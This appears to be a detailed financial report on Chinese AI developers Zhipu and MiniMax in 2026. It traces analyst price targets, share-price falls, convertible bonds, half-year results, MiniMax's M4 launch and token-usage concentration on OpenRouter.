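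The price rise also weakens JPMorgan's June argument. The bank now said DeepSeek had given up a lot of potential income at its old prices. DeepSeek had therefore spent months charging much less than it thought customers would pay, during the shortage of computing power that supposedly gave developers no reason to do so. Its low price had not been a sign of a weak model, and MiniMax's may not have been either.

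JPMorgan raised MiniMax's target by 63%, from HK$160 to HK$260, partly because of DeepSeek's price rise and partly because of Hailuo H3, a new video model. But the bank raised its revenue forecasts for 2027 to 2030 by only 11% to 21%. Since it kept the price-earnings ratio at 20, it must have expected at least about a third more profit on each dollar of 2030 revenue than before. This is a large change to make after a competitor's price rise, which the analysts warned DeepSeek could reverse.

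### Every target from June to August

The table gives JPMorgan's targets for December 2026 and the 2030 earnings per share needed to justify them, calculated with the bank's 15% discount rate. The calculation assumes that the bank used a price-earnings ratio of 30 for both companies until 21 July and 20 after that.

| Date in 2026 | Zhipu target | Zhipu earnings needed | MiniMax target | MiniMax earnings needed |
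|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 12 June | HK$950 | Multiple unknown | HK$1,100 | Multiple unknown |
| 12 June | HK$1,400 | HK$82 | HK$400 | HK$23 |
| 22 June | HK$1,800 | HK$105 | HK$400 | HK$23 |
| By 8 July | HK$2,000 | HK$117 | HK$300 | HK$17 |
| 11–13 July | HK$2,400 | HK$140 | HK$240 | HK$14 |
| 21 July | HK$1,600 | HK$140 | HK$160 | HK$14 |
| 16 August | HK$1,800 | HK$157 | HK$260 | HK$23 |

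JPMorgan probably set its HK$240 target for MiniMax on 11 July. It published a hold-equivalent rating on the company that day, according to Zhitong Finance's *A number of top investment banks push for buying ratings*.

Zhipu's required earnings nearly doubled in two months, even though its target fell by a third in July. MiniMax's required earnings fell by about 40% and then returned to roughly their June level, so the lower price-earnings ratio accounts for nearly all of the drop in its target from HK$400 in June to HK$260 in August. JPMorgan changed its forecasts of 2030 profits several times between June and August, though it seems unlikely that anyone could have learned that much about 2030 in that time.

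### Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley

Goldman Sachs had the opposite preference in July, rating Zhipu neutral and MiniMax a buy. Zhipu's shares had risen much further than MiniMax's, so investors could prefer MiniMax's cheaper shares without thinking it had the better models or disagreeing with JPMorgan about the two businesses. After K3's release, Goldman linked the fall in both companies' shares to worries about unstable prices and how long any Chinese developer could keep a lead.

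UBS and CICC, the sponsors of MiniMax's listing, also supported its shares that month.

Morgan Stanley agreed with JPMorgan about Zhipu but not about MiniMax. In August it raised its target for Zhipu from about HK$990 to HK$1,700 because the company had better access to computing power and new funding, according to 龙, in *摩根士丹利上调目标价近72%，智谱涨超4%*. Much like JPMorgan, it also thought Chinese developers were starting to compete on model quality instead of price. Morgan Stanley cut its target for MiniMax to HK$900 because it expected the company's growth to come later, but the new target was still about three and a half times JPMorgan's HK$260.

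## July to December 2026: share prices fall and MiniMax releases M4

Zhipu's shares peaked at HK$2,980 on 22 June and lost almost nine-tenths of their value over the next five months. On the morning of 20 November they traded at HK$323.60, below even JPMorgan's first target of HK$400, according to 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026).

MiniMax's shares fell earlier and further. They reached a record HK$1,330 in March and their lowest close, HK$87.40, on 25 November, according to 证券时报's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*, a Chinese newspaper article. (The March high was probably brief, since MiniMax's market value set a record on 1 April at a share price of about HK$1,050.)

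The prices for 13 July come from *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026). The approximate closes are calculated from reported percentage changes.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Price | Type of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | Zhipu | HK$2,980 | Day's high |
| 13 July | Zhipu | HK$1,645 | Close |
| 13 July | MiniMax | HK$222.80 | Close |
| 19 November | Zhipu | About HK$360 | Close |
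| 20 November | Zhipu | HK$323.60 | Morning |
| 23 November | Zhipu | About HK$340 | Close |
| 24 November | Zhipu | HK$329.40 | Morning |
| 24 November | MiniMax | About HK$101 | Close |
| 25 November | MiniMax | HK$87.40 | Close |
| 3 December | MiniMax | HK$132.60 | Close |
| 4 December | MiniMax | About HK$155 | Close |

Zhipu's shares still cost nearly three times their January offer price on 20 November. MiniMax's shares had fallen below their offer price of HK$165 by 22 October, according to earlier coverage listed in 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). Their lowest close was about half the offer price.

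### The end of the lock-ups and the new share sales

Zhipu's cornerstone investors could sell from 7 July, when their lock-up ended. They held about 26 million shares, so the number available to trade rose from roughly 17 million to 43 million. This should have eased the scarcity that had helped push the price up. But the price had already fallen by more than 10% on 26 June and by more than 15% on 2 July, and it closed almost unchanged on 13 July. Investors may have sold early because they knew when the lock-up would end. It is unclear how many shares the cornerstone investors sold.

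For MiniMax, 证券时报 lists the release of a large number of shares among the causes of the fall, but gives no figures.

A more important date for Zhipu is 7 January 2027, when pre-listing shareholders can start selling. They cannot sell all their shares on the exchange immediately, because 224.5 million of Zhipu's 488 million shares were still unlisted at the end of November. The approaching date could have discouraged buyers that month, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

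Both companies also sold new shares in July. Buyers of Zhipu's HK$31.4 billion offering had lost 44% on paper after seven days, according to a Wallstreetcn headline of 21 July. Zhipu's share count has grown by about 9% since March, and MiniMax's by a similar amount since February. Even if the companies had wasted all the money they raised, the new shares would have reduced the value of each share by only about 9%.

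The sales could have done more harm by worrying investors about how much cash the companies needed. MiniMax was seeking $2 billion in the week before its shares fell 17% on 13 July. Yan, its founder, had promised to take no salary until the company achieved artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can. But shares in other AI companies fell that day too, so the fundraising can't explain the whole drop.

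In February JPMorgan expected Zhipu to need 5 billion yuan of outside money in 2026. Zhipu's July share sale and later convertible bonds raised about 47 billion yuan, more than nine times as much. It probably raised some of this because investors were willing to provide it, so the total overstates what it needed for the year.

### Rivals, computing power and the wider market

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within days Zhipu's shares fell 28.5% in one session. No other explanation for a single drop in the shares fits the timing as well. Investors had been paying for Zhipu's lead among Chinese models, and K3 took that lead. But 张 called K3 only the trigger in a headline, and K3 can't explain the fall from HK$2,980 to HK$1,645, which came before its release.

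In February JPMorgan had praised MiniMax for releasing a new model about every two months, but after M3 the company went more than four months without a new text model. It then released M3.1 Flash on 19 October at a much lower price, to compete for customers who wanted good value. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax had already fallen by more than 10% on 15 October, and a week later MiniMax was trading below its offer price.

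A shortage of computing power also worried investors, according to 财新网. Jefferies, an American investment bank, questioned on 7 September whether Zhipu could sustain its growth, 信報 reported, because its supply of computing power was growing unevenly and its revenue came from a small number of customers who could easily switch. But the shortage already existed in the spring, when the shares were rising and JPMorgan treated it as good news for prices. The shortage can therefore explain slower growth, but not why investors changed their minds.

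The wider market fell much less than either share. The Hang Seng Index opened at 25,805 on the Thursday in August when Morgan Stanley raised its target for Zhipu, and closed at 22,273 on 4 December, according to 金融界's *港股收评：恒指跌1.17%、科指跌1.38%* (2026), a drop of 14%. The market had more effect on some days. Zhipu's 10% fall on the morning of 20 November followed losses of more than 2% in the main American indices, and South Korean shares fell by more than 4% that day.

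### Investors paid less for each dollar of sales

Both companies' sales grew quickly while their shares fell. The table compares market value with annualized revenue at several dates. Zhipu's November figure uses the company's guidance of $2.4 billion for the end of 2026, which it may not reach.

| | Market value | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 1 April | $52 billion | $250 million (API only, March) | About 210 |
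| Zhipu, 13 July | $93 billion | $1 billion (press reports, July) | About 93 |
| Zhipu, 24 November | $21 billion | $2.4 billion (guidance for year-end) | About 9 |
| MiniMax, 1 April | $43 billion | $150 million (February) | About 280 |
| MiniMax, 3 December | $6 billion | $800 million (August) | About 7 |

If Zhipu achieves only half its guidance, the November multiple is still only about 17. In April JPMorgan had estimated that the share prices implied annualized revenue of $1 billion at Zhipu and $700 million at MiniMax by the end of the year. Both companies apparently passed those figures by August, so investors who had bought because they expected fast growth lost money even though they were right about the growth.

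Jefferies raised its forecasts of Zhipu's revenue for 2026 to 2029 by between 37% and 119%, but cut its target price by 9% to HK$1,183.79. The target fell because Jefferies valued the cloud business at 30 times annualized revenue instead of 50, to bring the multiple closer to those of foreign competitors. It preferred companies that own their computing power as well as their models, such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

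The scarcity premium was probably shrinking too. In April JPMorgan had expected it to last another 6 to 12 months. In November Anthropic listed in New York at a market value of nearly $1.5 trillion, which gave international investors a much larger model developer to buy. MiniMax's shares fell 20.5% in the three trading days to 18 November, even though mainland Chinese investors bought HK$596 million more of them than they sold, so the net selling came from other investors. This is consistent with international funds moving money into Anthropic, but doesn't prove it.

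### Zhipu's convertible bonds

Zhipu owes 20.14 billion yuan (about $3 billion) on its convertible bonds, which pay no interest and fall due in 2027. The conversion price is HK$892.50, according to Zhipu's monthly filing, *智谱:股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月*.

For each HK$892.50 that Zhipu owes, the lender can take one share instead. If the share price is HK$1,200, the lender converts and gains HK$307.50. If it is HK$329.40, as on 24 November, converting would lose HK$563.10, so the lender waits to be repaid. Lenders accept no interest because they might make a large gain. They give up the income they could have earned elsewhere, but they get their money back even if the shares collapse, unless Zhipu defaults.

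If every lender converts, Zhipu issues 26.4 million shares, about 5% of the current total, and repays nothing. If the share price stays below HK$892.50, Zhipu has to repay the full 20.14 billion yuan, which is more than four and a half years of research spending at the rate of the first half of 2026. The price would have to rise 171% from its 24 November level to make conversion worthwhile. The amount outstanding didn't change in November.

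Zhipu could probably repay the bonds if it kept most of the roughly 27 billion yuan from its July share sale, but it raised that money to buy computing power and train models. It could also borrow again or sell more shares. At HK$329.40 a share, it would have to sell about 71 million shares to cover the debt. That is nearly 15% of the current total and almost three times the number it would issue if the bonds were converted.

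The bonds can't have caused the collapse in July, because Zhipu issued them after its share sale. They may have added to the pressure on its share price in the autumn. Funds that buy convertible bonds often short the company's shares to reduce their risk, and other investors may have worried about how Zhipu would repay. No public figures show how large either effect was.

### The half-year results

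The companies published their first-half 2026 results in August. The MiniMax figures marked "about" are calculated from percentages and monthly averages in its accounts.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 953.9 million yuan | About $117 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | 400% | About 280% |
| Gross margin, first half of 2025 | 50.0% | 12.1% |
| Gross margin, first half of 2026 | 26.4% | 17.9% |
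| Gross profit | 252 million yuan | About $21 million |
| Research and development | 2,131 million yuan | About $294 million |
| Research spending per yuan or dollar of revenue, first half of 2025 | 8.35 yuan | About $4 |
| Research spending per yuan or dollar of revenue, first half of 2026 | 2.23 yuan | About $2.50 |

Revenue was well ahead of what analysts expected early in the year. In six months Zhipu earned 62% of the revenue that GF Securities had forecast for all of 2026, and MiniMax earned 53% of the April consensus. Sales also sped up during the summer. MiniMax's annualized revenue of $800 million in August implies about $67 million for that month, more than half of what it had earned in the previous six months.

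Both companies' gross margins were too low to allow the net margins that JPMorgan had forecast for 2030. Zhipu's cloud gross margin rose from minus 0.4% to 24.6% in a year, but only about two percentage points of that rise came in the first half of 2026, while Zhipu was raising prices sharply. Jefferies expected the margin to fall in the second half of 2026, as Zhipu started using new clusters of Chinese chips and resumed selling its coding subscription.

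Research spending exceeded gross profit by about 1.9 billion yuan at Zhipu and $273 million at MiniMax. In June JPMorgan had forecast an adjusted loss of $432 million for MiniMax in the whole of 2026, so the company had used up about 63% of that in six months before counting any selling or administrative costs. (The comparison is rough, because research spending includes shares given to staff, which the adjusted loss leaves out.)

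Zhipu didn't intend to spend less. According to Jiang, Tang told staff in July that the company would devote the next two years to frontier research and "would not pursue short-term monetisation from AI applications". Tang's plan fits JPMorgan's forecast that Zhipu would not make a profit before 2029, but makes the bank's forecast of a 20% margin a year later look harder to achieve.

On 5 October Goldman Sachs raised Zhipu from neutral to buy while cutting its target by just over 3% to HK$1,560, according to Now Finance's *高盛料研發開支拖累智譜今年蝕更多* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. Goldman thought the lower share price offered a better balance of risk and reward. It also reported that large technology companies would start sharing revenue with Zhipu in October, and that this revenue would have a higher margin than Zhipu's other sales. This supports JPMorgan's July argument that open weights could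 eventually bring in money. Goldman still expected Zhipu to lose 5.1 billion yuan in 2026 and did not expect the loss to shrink much until 2028.

### JPMorgan's note of 4 November

On 4 November, JPMorgan argued that investors had become too pessimistic about Chinese model developers. It kept Zhipu as its first choice and admitted that demand beyond coding was late.

智通财经 reported that JPMorgan compared AI models to a new generation of workers, and their developers to the schools that train them. Businesses hire a model for a job only once it can do the job well enough, so demand grows in steps. Demand for AI coding took off in late 2025, when models became reliable enough to write software, and the next step would be wider office work. JPMorgan thought China was still at the coding step, at least six months behind the United States, but would follow the same path.

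The comparison explains a pause in demand, but it would also explain a much longer one. A model that is nearly good enough for law firms earns almost nothing from them, and outsiders cannot tell how close it is. The six-month lag is the easiest part to test. If the lag is right and American offices are already buying, Chinese demand beyond coding should be visible in the companies' accounts for the first half of 2027.

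JPMorgan also tried to reconcile falling prices with pricing power, arguing that a leading developer can charge more for its best model, sell a cheap one to customers who care about price, and keep cutting the cost of running both. It cited Zhipu's cheaper inference and higher cloud margin. But the 80% fall in inference cost is for the same hardware, and Zhipu was adding new Chinese chips, so its actual costs may have fallen by less.

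Both shares fell by more than 10% on the morning of 16 November and by about as much again on the 20th. Clients who bought because of the note had a bad few weeks, but the falls don't show that the bank was wrong about the shares' value, since shares can stay underpriced for a long time.

In the note, JPMorgan expected Zhipu to release GLM-5.5 or GLM-6 in November and MiniMax to release a model called M3 Pro the same month. The bank said it might take a more positive view of MiniMax if customers accepted M3 Pro and the company could charge frontier prices for it.

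### MiniMax's M4

MiniMax released M4 on the evening of 3 December. It appears to have replaced the planned M3 Pro, though it is unclear whether MiniMax still plans a model with that name. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, more than six times as many as M3. It uses 66 billion of them for each token, about three times as many as M3 uses. It accepts text and images and can take in a million tokens at once.

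MiniMax reported that M4 came first among Chinese open models on 27 of 30 measures, covering areas such as coding, research, chip design and finance. The scores are the company's own, and the comparison excludes closed Chinese models. 财新网 noted that M4 still trailed the best closed models from abroad. MiniMax planned to publish the weights within weeks, after safety tests.

The most unusual part of the launch was that MiniMax adapted M4 to run on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips and on the Zhenwu M890, from Alibaba's chip business. 刘 (2026), in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*, links the Chinese chips to training, but 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) states clearly that MiniMax used them only for inference.

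Each Ascend chip produced 1,589 tokens a second while serving about 16 users at 100 tokens a second each. That was about three times the output of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, a chip with twice the memory and nearly eight times the computing power. The models differed as well as the chips, so the result doesn't mean that Huawei's chip is better than Nvidia's. Much of the gain comes from M4's design, which stores about a quarter as much information about each earlier token as MiniMax's previous design and moves most of it from the chip's limited memory to ordinary storage drives. Reports disagree on who ran the test. 证券时报 credits the research firm SemiAnalysis, while 中国基金报's *逆市拉升，MiniMax一度涨超45%* (2026) credits MiniMax.

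If the numbers hold up in everyday use, MiniMax would be less exposed to American chip restrictions and could serve more customers with the chips it can buy. It would also depend more on Alibaba, which already owns part of the company and rents it computing power.

In China, M4 costs 5 yuan per million tokens for new input, 0.30 yuan for cached input and 20 yuan for output. The table applies JPMorgan's June formula to those prices. MiniMax halved M3's price after its first week.

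| Model | Blended price per million tokens |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M3, first week of June | About 2.90 yuan |
| MiniMax M3, after the cut | About 1.45 yuan |
| MiniMax M4 | 2.95 yuan |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3, at August prices | About 5.45 yuan |

M4 therefore costs twice as much as M3 did after its price cut, and almost exactly what M3 cost in the week before the cut. In June JPMorgan concluded that customers had refused to pay that earlier price for M3, which is a much smaller model than M4.

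By this measure M4 does not meet the November condition yet. Its price is a little over half of Zhipu's. It is also about a fifth of what Kimi K3 cost in July, if the price relative to GLM-5.2 that The Standard reported still holds. A developer could charge more for a model at the Chinese frontier. MiniMax has set a higher price than before, but it has to maintain that price. In June JPMorgan wanted to see a premium last for a full quarter, which for M4 would mean until early March 2027.

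M4 has a better chance of passing the test JPMorgan used in August, which was whether any rival offered more ability for the same price or less. If M4 is as good as the best Chinese open models, it would pass easily at half of Zhipu's price. The bank's two tests can therefore give opposite results for the same model, because a low price helps M4 in the August test and counts against it in the November one. Independent scores and a few months of sales would help to settle which test matters more.

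### The share price on 4 December

Investors reacted strongly but briefly to M4. MiniMax's shares rose by nearly 48% on the morning of 4 December, to about HK$196, but closed up just over 17%, according to 第一财经's *港股收盘丨恒指跌1.17% MINIMAX-W收涨超17%* (2026). The closing price was about a fifth below the morning's peak. Investors traded more than HK$14 billion of shares, about a quarter of the company's value.

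The shares had also risen 19% on 3 December, before the evening announcement (马, 2026, *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%*). Some investors may have expected the release. Others may have been buying back after the November low, since both companies' shares had gained more than 20% on the afternoon of 27 November. 财新网 reported the same day that Apple had removed a MiniMax chat app from its store over sexual content, so investors were evidently responding to something else.

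Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 20% on the morning after MiniMax released M4 and closed up about 2%, according to 证券时报's *港股收评：恒生指数跌1.17% 恒生科技指数跌1.38%*. In July, a rival's new model had sent Zhipu's shares down by more than a quarter. Investors seem to have initially taken M4 as good news for Chinese developers in general.

### JPMorgan's targets and the latest prices

JPMorgan's highest surviving target for Zhipu, HK$2,000, dates from after the half-year results. The shares would have to rise about sixfold from their 24 November price of HK$329.40 to reach it by the end of December. The table uses that price because the market reports for early December give only percentage changes for Zhipu. For MiniMax, it uses the 4 December close of about HK$155. The February target for Zhipu was for the end of the year, and MiniMax's probably was too.

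| JPMorgan report | Zhipu target | Latest price against target | MiniMax target | Latest price against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | HK$400 | 18% below | HK$700 | 78% below |
| 12 June | HK$1,400 | 76% below | HK$400 | 61% below |
| 22 June | HK$1,800 | 82% below | No change | 61% below |
| 21 July | HK$1,600 | 79% below | HK$160 | 3% below |
| 16 August | HK$1,800 | 82% below | HK$260 | 40% below |
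| After the half-year results | HK$2,000 | 84% below | No later target known | – |

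## Which Chinese developers are still competing in December 2026

The press summaries of JPMorgan's February report don't give the bank's criteria for counting developers, so checking its "fewer than ten" figure against today's field requires a separate rule. A reasonable one is to count a company if it has released its own general-purpose language model since early June 2026, the model does well on an independent ranking, and the company can pay to develop the next one.

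Two rankings cover most of the field. Artificial Analysis (2026) tests models on coding, science and office work and combines the results into one score, while Arena ranks models by users' votes. A developer passes if one of its models scores at least 30 on Artificial Analysis or places in the top 30 of any Arena list. The score threshold is lenient, since the best model scored 58 in October. The Arena places below are for 16–22 November and come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

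| Company | Latest main model | Money for the next one | Independent standing | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | M4 (December) | July share sale | Score of 47 | Yes |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | About $7.5 billion raised in 2026 by August | Score of 46, 29th on Arena | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max (November) | Its other businesses and a share sale | 18th on Arena for agents | Yes |
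| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 (August) | About 47 billion yuan raised since July | Score of 32, 30th on Arena | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash 1017 (October) | About 50 billion yuan raised, more on the way | Score of 32 | Yes |
| Tencent | Hy4 Flash (November) | Its other businesses | Hy4 is on two Arena lists, places unclear | Probably |
| ByteDance | Doubao 2.0 (February), later versions unclear | Its other businesses | Unclear for language models | Unclear |
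| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Flash (in use by October) | Its other businesses | Third most used on OpenRouter in early October | Unclear |
| StepFun | Step 5 Preview (in use by October) | Unclear | Fourth most used on OpenRouter in early October | Unclear |
| Meituan | LongCat 2.0 (June) | Its other businesses | Top three on OpenRouter in June | Unclear |
| Baidu | Ernie, latest version unclear | Its other businesses | Unclear | Unclear |

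Five companies clearly pass and Tencent probably does. It would be surprising to leave ByteDance off any list. Meituan has a good case too, since Fortune (2026) reported that its LongCat 2.0 performed about as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's February models. If all the unclear cases pass, the total is 11. "Fewer than ten" is therefore about right if it counts only companies with a proven strong model, but probably too low if it includes every company seriously trying to build one.

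The result depends heavily on the pass mark. Zhipu and DeepSeek would fail on the Artificial Analysis index if the mark were raised from 30 to 45. The result also depends on the version of the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the previous version and ranked fourth of 215 models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On the October version, which relies more on private tests and has harder science tasks, it scored 46, 12 points behind the leader. By 30 November it was 18 points behind Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2, and the ten models above it were all foreign. Artificial Analysis scored M4 at 47 in December, presumably on the same version.

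Arena's voters see much smaller differences. Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, was the highest-ranked Chinese model on the overall list, in 22nd place with 1,488 points. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527. On Arena's scale, a 39-point gap means voters prefer the leader about 56% of the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 were in 29th and 30th place, although Artificial Analysis put them 14 points apart. Voters mostly judge how good an answer looks, while Artificial Analysis sets long tasks that a model can fail outright. The Artificial Analysis tests are therefore more relevant to a business that wants an agent to work unsupervised.

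### Entries and exits since February

The exits seem to have ended before JPMorgan described them. Caixin Global (2025) reported in December that several of the best-known start-ups had stopped developing foundation models. No well-known Chinese developer appears to have left the sector, merged or been bought since February 2026.

Several companies have entered or returned instead. Of the three companies from other industries that Osawa named, miHoYo is the closest to a newcomer, though it is unclear whether it has released a language model. Xiaomi and Meituan both had models before February, but Meituan's LongCat 2.0 was a much bigger effort than its earlier ones. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Meituan said it trained the model entirely on Chinese chips.

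Tencent, which relied on DeepSeek's model in 2025, made the most successful return. It released Hy4 Flash on 16 November, and within two weeks it was the second most used model on OpenRouter.

These companies are less independent of each other than their number suggests. Alibaba and Tencent had already invested in several of the independents, and Tencent is now backing DeepSeek's new funding round of at least $12 billion, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). Small stakes give Alibaba and Tencent part of any profit without giving them control.

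### A few developers have most of the usage

A market can have a dozen serious developers and still be very concentrated. The table measures concentration by the four largest developers' combined share of tokens on OpenRouter in each of two weeks. It uses figures from Chu (2026), *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, and 宋 (2026), *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%，是美国的11.9倍*. MiniMax's November figure is an estimate from the published total for Chinese models.

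| Developer | 5–11 October, trillion tokens | Share of platform | 23–29 November, trillion tokens | Share of platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 41.0 | 24% | 113.5 | 45% |
| Tencent | 8.3 | 5% | 26.6 | 11% |
| Zhipu | 12.2 | 7% | 16.4 | 6% |
| MiniMax | Not among the top five models | – | About 4.9 | 2% |
| Xiaomi | 11.5 | 7% | Not among the top ten models | – |
| StepFun | 8.8 | 5% | Not among the top ten models | – |
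| Four largest Chinese developers | 73.5 | 43% | About 161 | 64% |

The four largest Chinese developers' share of all tokens rose from 43% to 64% in seven weeks. Both figures are minimums because the published lists leave out less popular models.

The four largest developers' share is even higher among Chinese models alone. The seven Chinese models in the November top ten processed 165.9 trillion tokens, and the four largest developers accounted for 97% of that. The list leaves out about 68 trillion tokens from less popular models of all nationalities. Even if all of those tokens had gone to other Chinese developers, the four largest would have had 69% of Chinese usage.

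DeepSeek accounted for most of the increase, and one of its models processed more tokens than the other nine in the top ten combined. The other rankings change quickly. Gul noted that Xiaomi's models once handled nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens. In late November the tenth-placed model processed about 4.3 trillion tokens, so no single Xiaomi model could have handled more than 1.7% of the total.

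### What OpenRouter's figures include and miss

OpenRouter counts only the requests that pass through its own service, so it misses developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, on-premise installations and consumer apps (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*). Its figures therefore leave out most use by Zhipu's on-premise customers and nearly all use of Doubao and Yuanbao. OpenRouter's users also tend to be independent developers, according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*, so they probably care more about price than large companies do.

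Mainland China accounts for only about 5–6% of OpenRouter's token volume, according to leonliao's *China AI System #4*. OpenRouter data is therefore useful for judging how well Chinese models sell to foreign developers, but of little use for estimating market shares inside China.

The reported gap in tokens between Chinese and American models depends on how many models are counted. 宋 reported that Chinese models had 11.9 times as many tokens as American ones in one week of late November, while 刘 reported about nine times for the same week. Both used the same Chinese total, but 宋 counted nine models, while 刘 counted ten by including one more American model.

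Tokens also measure the amount of text, not the number of jobs. An agent that sends a large program back to the model at every step uses far more tokens than someone asking a question. 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一*, reports shares of both tokens and text requests for the week to 6 December. DeepSeek's two leading models had 42.2% of tokens, but the company had 30.6% of requests. Four American companies together had 46.9% of requests, and four Chinese companies had 43.9%. On these figures, an average DeepSeek request used about 40,000 tokens, compared with 24,000 for everyone else.

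Free use counts as well. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was in the top nine in mid-November in a version that cost nothing.

### Tokens are a poor guide to revenue

Tencent charges 0.50 yuan per million tokens for new input to Hy4 Flash, 0.02 yuan for cached input and 2 yuan for output. Under JPMorgan's June formula, the blended price is about 0.29 yuan, or 4 US cents. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output, or $1.42 blended.

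At those prices, Tencent's 26.6 trillion tokens in late November would have brought in about $1.1 million for the week. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked eighth with around 4.5 trillion tokens but would have brought in more than $6 million. These are rough estimates because the mix of input and output tokens varies, and some customers pay other hosts instead of the developer.

OpenRouter's own spending figures are consistent with this. Coding accounted for 16.2% of all spending on the platform in the week to 22 November, according to *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026).

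| Model | Share of spending on writing code |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | 22.0% |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 10.1% |
| Google, Gemini 4 Carbon | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek, V4.1 Flash 1017 | 5.2% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro received nearly twice as much of this money as DeepSeek's model. Yet it processed only 4.07 trillion tokens of all kinds that week, against DeepSeek's 65.1 trillion, according to *Los LLM chinos extienden su ventaja en el uso de API* (2026), a Spanish-language report from China.org.cn. This fits JPMorgan's argument that developers can charge more for stronger models. It also means the developer with the most usage may not earn the most.

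### Are Tencent and Alibaba earning the most?

JPMorgan's profit claim was about China, where the platforms' apps give them an advantage. No public figures break down AI profit by company, and the revenue figures don't all measure the same thing. All the August figures below except MiniMax's come from 虎嗅's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026).

| Source of revenue | Date in 2026 | Annualized revenue |
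|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, models and AI services | June, company forecast | About $1.5 billion |
| Alibaba, all AI-related cloud products | January to March | About $5.2 billion |
| AI cloud services in China, all providers | August | $7.3 billion |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot together | August | About $2 billion |
| MiniMax | August | $0.8 billion |

In models and closely related services alone, the four independents together earned almost twice as much as Alibaba, a better result for them than JPMorgan's argument would suggest. The split is also much more even than in the token figures, since press reports in July put Zhipu alone at about $1 billion.

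The platforms are well ahead of the independents once computing revenue is included. Alibaba reported about 9 billion yuan of AI-related cloud revenue for the first three months of 2026, more than nine times Zhipu's total revenue for the first six months. Some of this revenue comes from the independents. In the first half of the year, MiniMax paid Alibaba's cloud division the equivalent of about 65% of MiniMax's revenue, so Alibaba can earn money from MiniMax's growth even if MiniMax never makes a profit.

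Usage on OpenRouter is very weak evidence about JPMorgan's claim, because so little of it comes from mainland China. Tencent was the only one of the three big platforms with a model in OpenRouter's top ten in late November, which seems to contradict JPMorgan. But Doubao alone had about 100 million daily users in January, and OpenRouter counts none of their conversations. ByteDance is private, so it is unclear how much money Doubao makes.

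The platforms' lead in AI revenue does not yet amount to the lasting, concentrated profit that JPMorgan expected. Tencent and Alibaba spent about 120 billion yuan, or nearly $18 billion, on AI-related capital investment in a single quarter, more than twice the annualized revenue of China's entire AI cloud market. The equipment should last for several years, and some of it will improve advertising and shopping, where the extra income won't appear as AI revenue. For now, the revenue lead only makes JPMorgan's expected outcome more plausible than one in which the independents earn most of the money.

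### What keeps developers in the race

The field has not shrunk, probably mainly because the big platform companies can fund AI from their other businesses. That income lets Alibaba keep developing Qwen through years of losses, and Tencent can do the same with Hunyuan. But even Alibaba announced plans to sell HK$80 billion of new shares to help pay for AI, its first such sale since listing in Hong Kong.

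The independents have also raised far more from investors than they have earned from customers. DeepSeek, which had long relied on its parent hedge fund, raised about 50 billion yuan in its first outside round. According to widely shared notes of a meeting with investors, its founder, Liang, hoped to spend the money within six months. The highest reported figure for the second round was $15 billion, and by 19 November the Chinese press had identified 31 investors.

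The stock market is another, less reliable source of money. Fortune reported in April that Zhipu planned to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, MiniMax was also preparing a second listing, and Moonshot was considering an offering in Hong Kong. In July JPMorgan expected Zhipu and MiniMax to hold two more funding rounds each across 2026 and 2027, according to 许. Their shares have since fallen so far that they would have to issue many more to raise the same amount. StepFun's finances are harder to judge. A 财新网 headline on 3 December reported that it had set aside nearly 100 million yuan to buy back former employees' share options, but training a leading model costs far more than that.

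Open weights still make it easier for developers to start competing, but do less to help them continue. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that open models make it cheap to use AI in Chinese factories, logistics and robotics. That gives officials a reason to support these models and to want several suppliers. It is unclear whether state support has kept any of the 11 companies in business.

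### What could still reduce the number

Training is becoming more expensive again. Chinese developers began moving to models with a trillion parameters in 2025, and Kimi K3 and M4 both have nearly three trillion. ByteDance reportedly wants to build models with five to ten trillion. To keep up, a developer without a large parent company would have to raise money on DeepSeek's scale or find a cheaper way to improve its models. Zhipu found a cheaper way with GLM-5.3, which reused an existing base model, but GLM-5.3 now scores well below Kimi K3.1 Pro and M4.

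Low prices put pressure on the same companies. Hy4 Flash costs about a tenth as much as M4 by JPMorgan's formula. It is a weaker model, but it is good enough for many routine jobs. Tencent can afford to serve those jobs cheaply to attract cloud customers, whereas MiniMax needs API revenue to pay for research.

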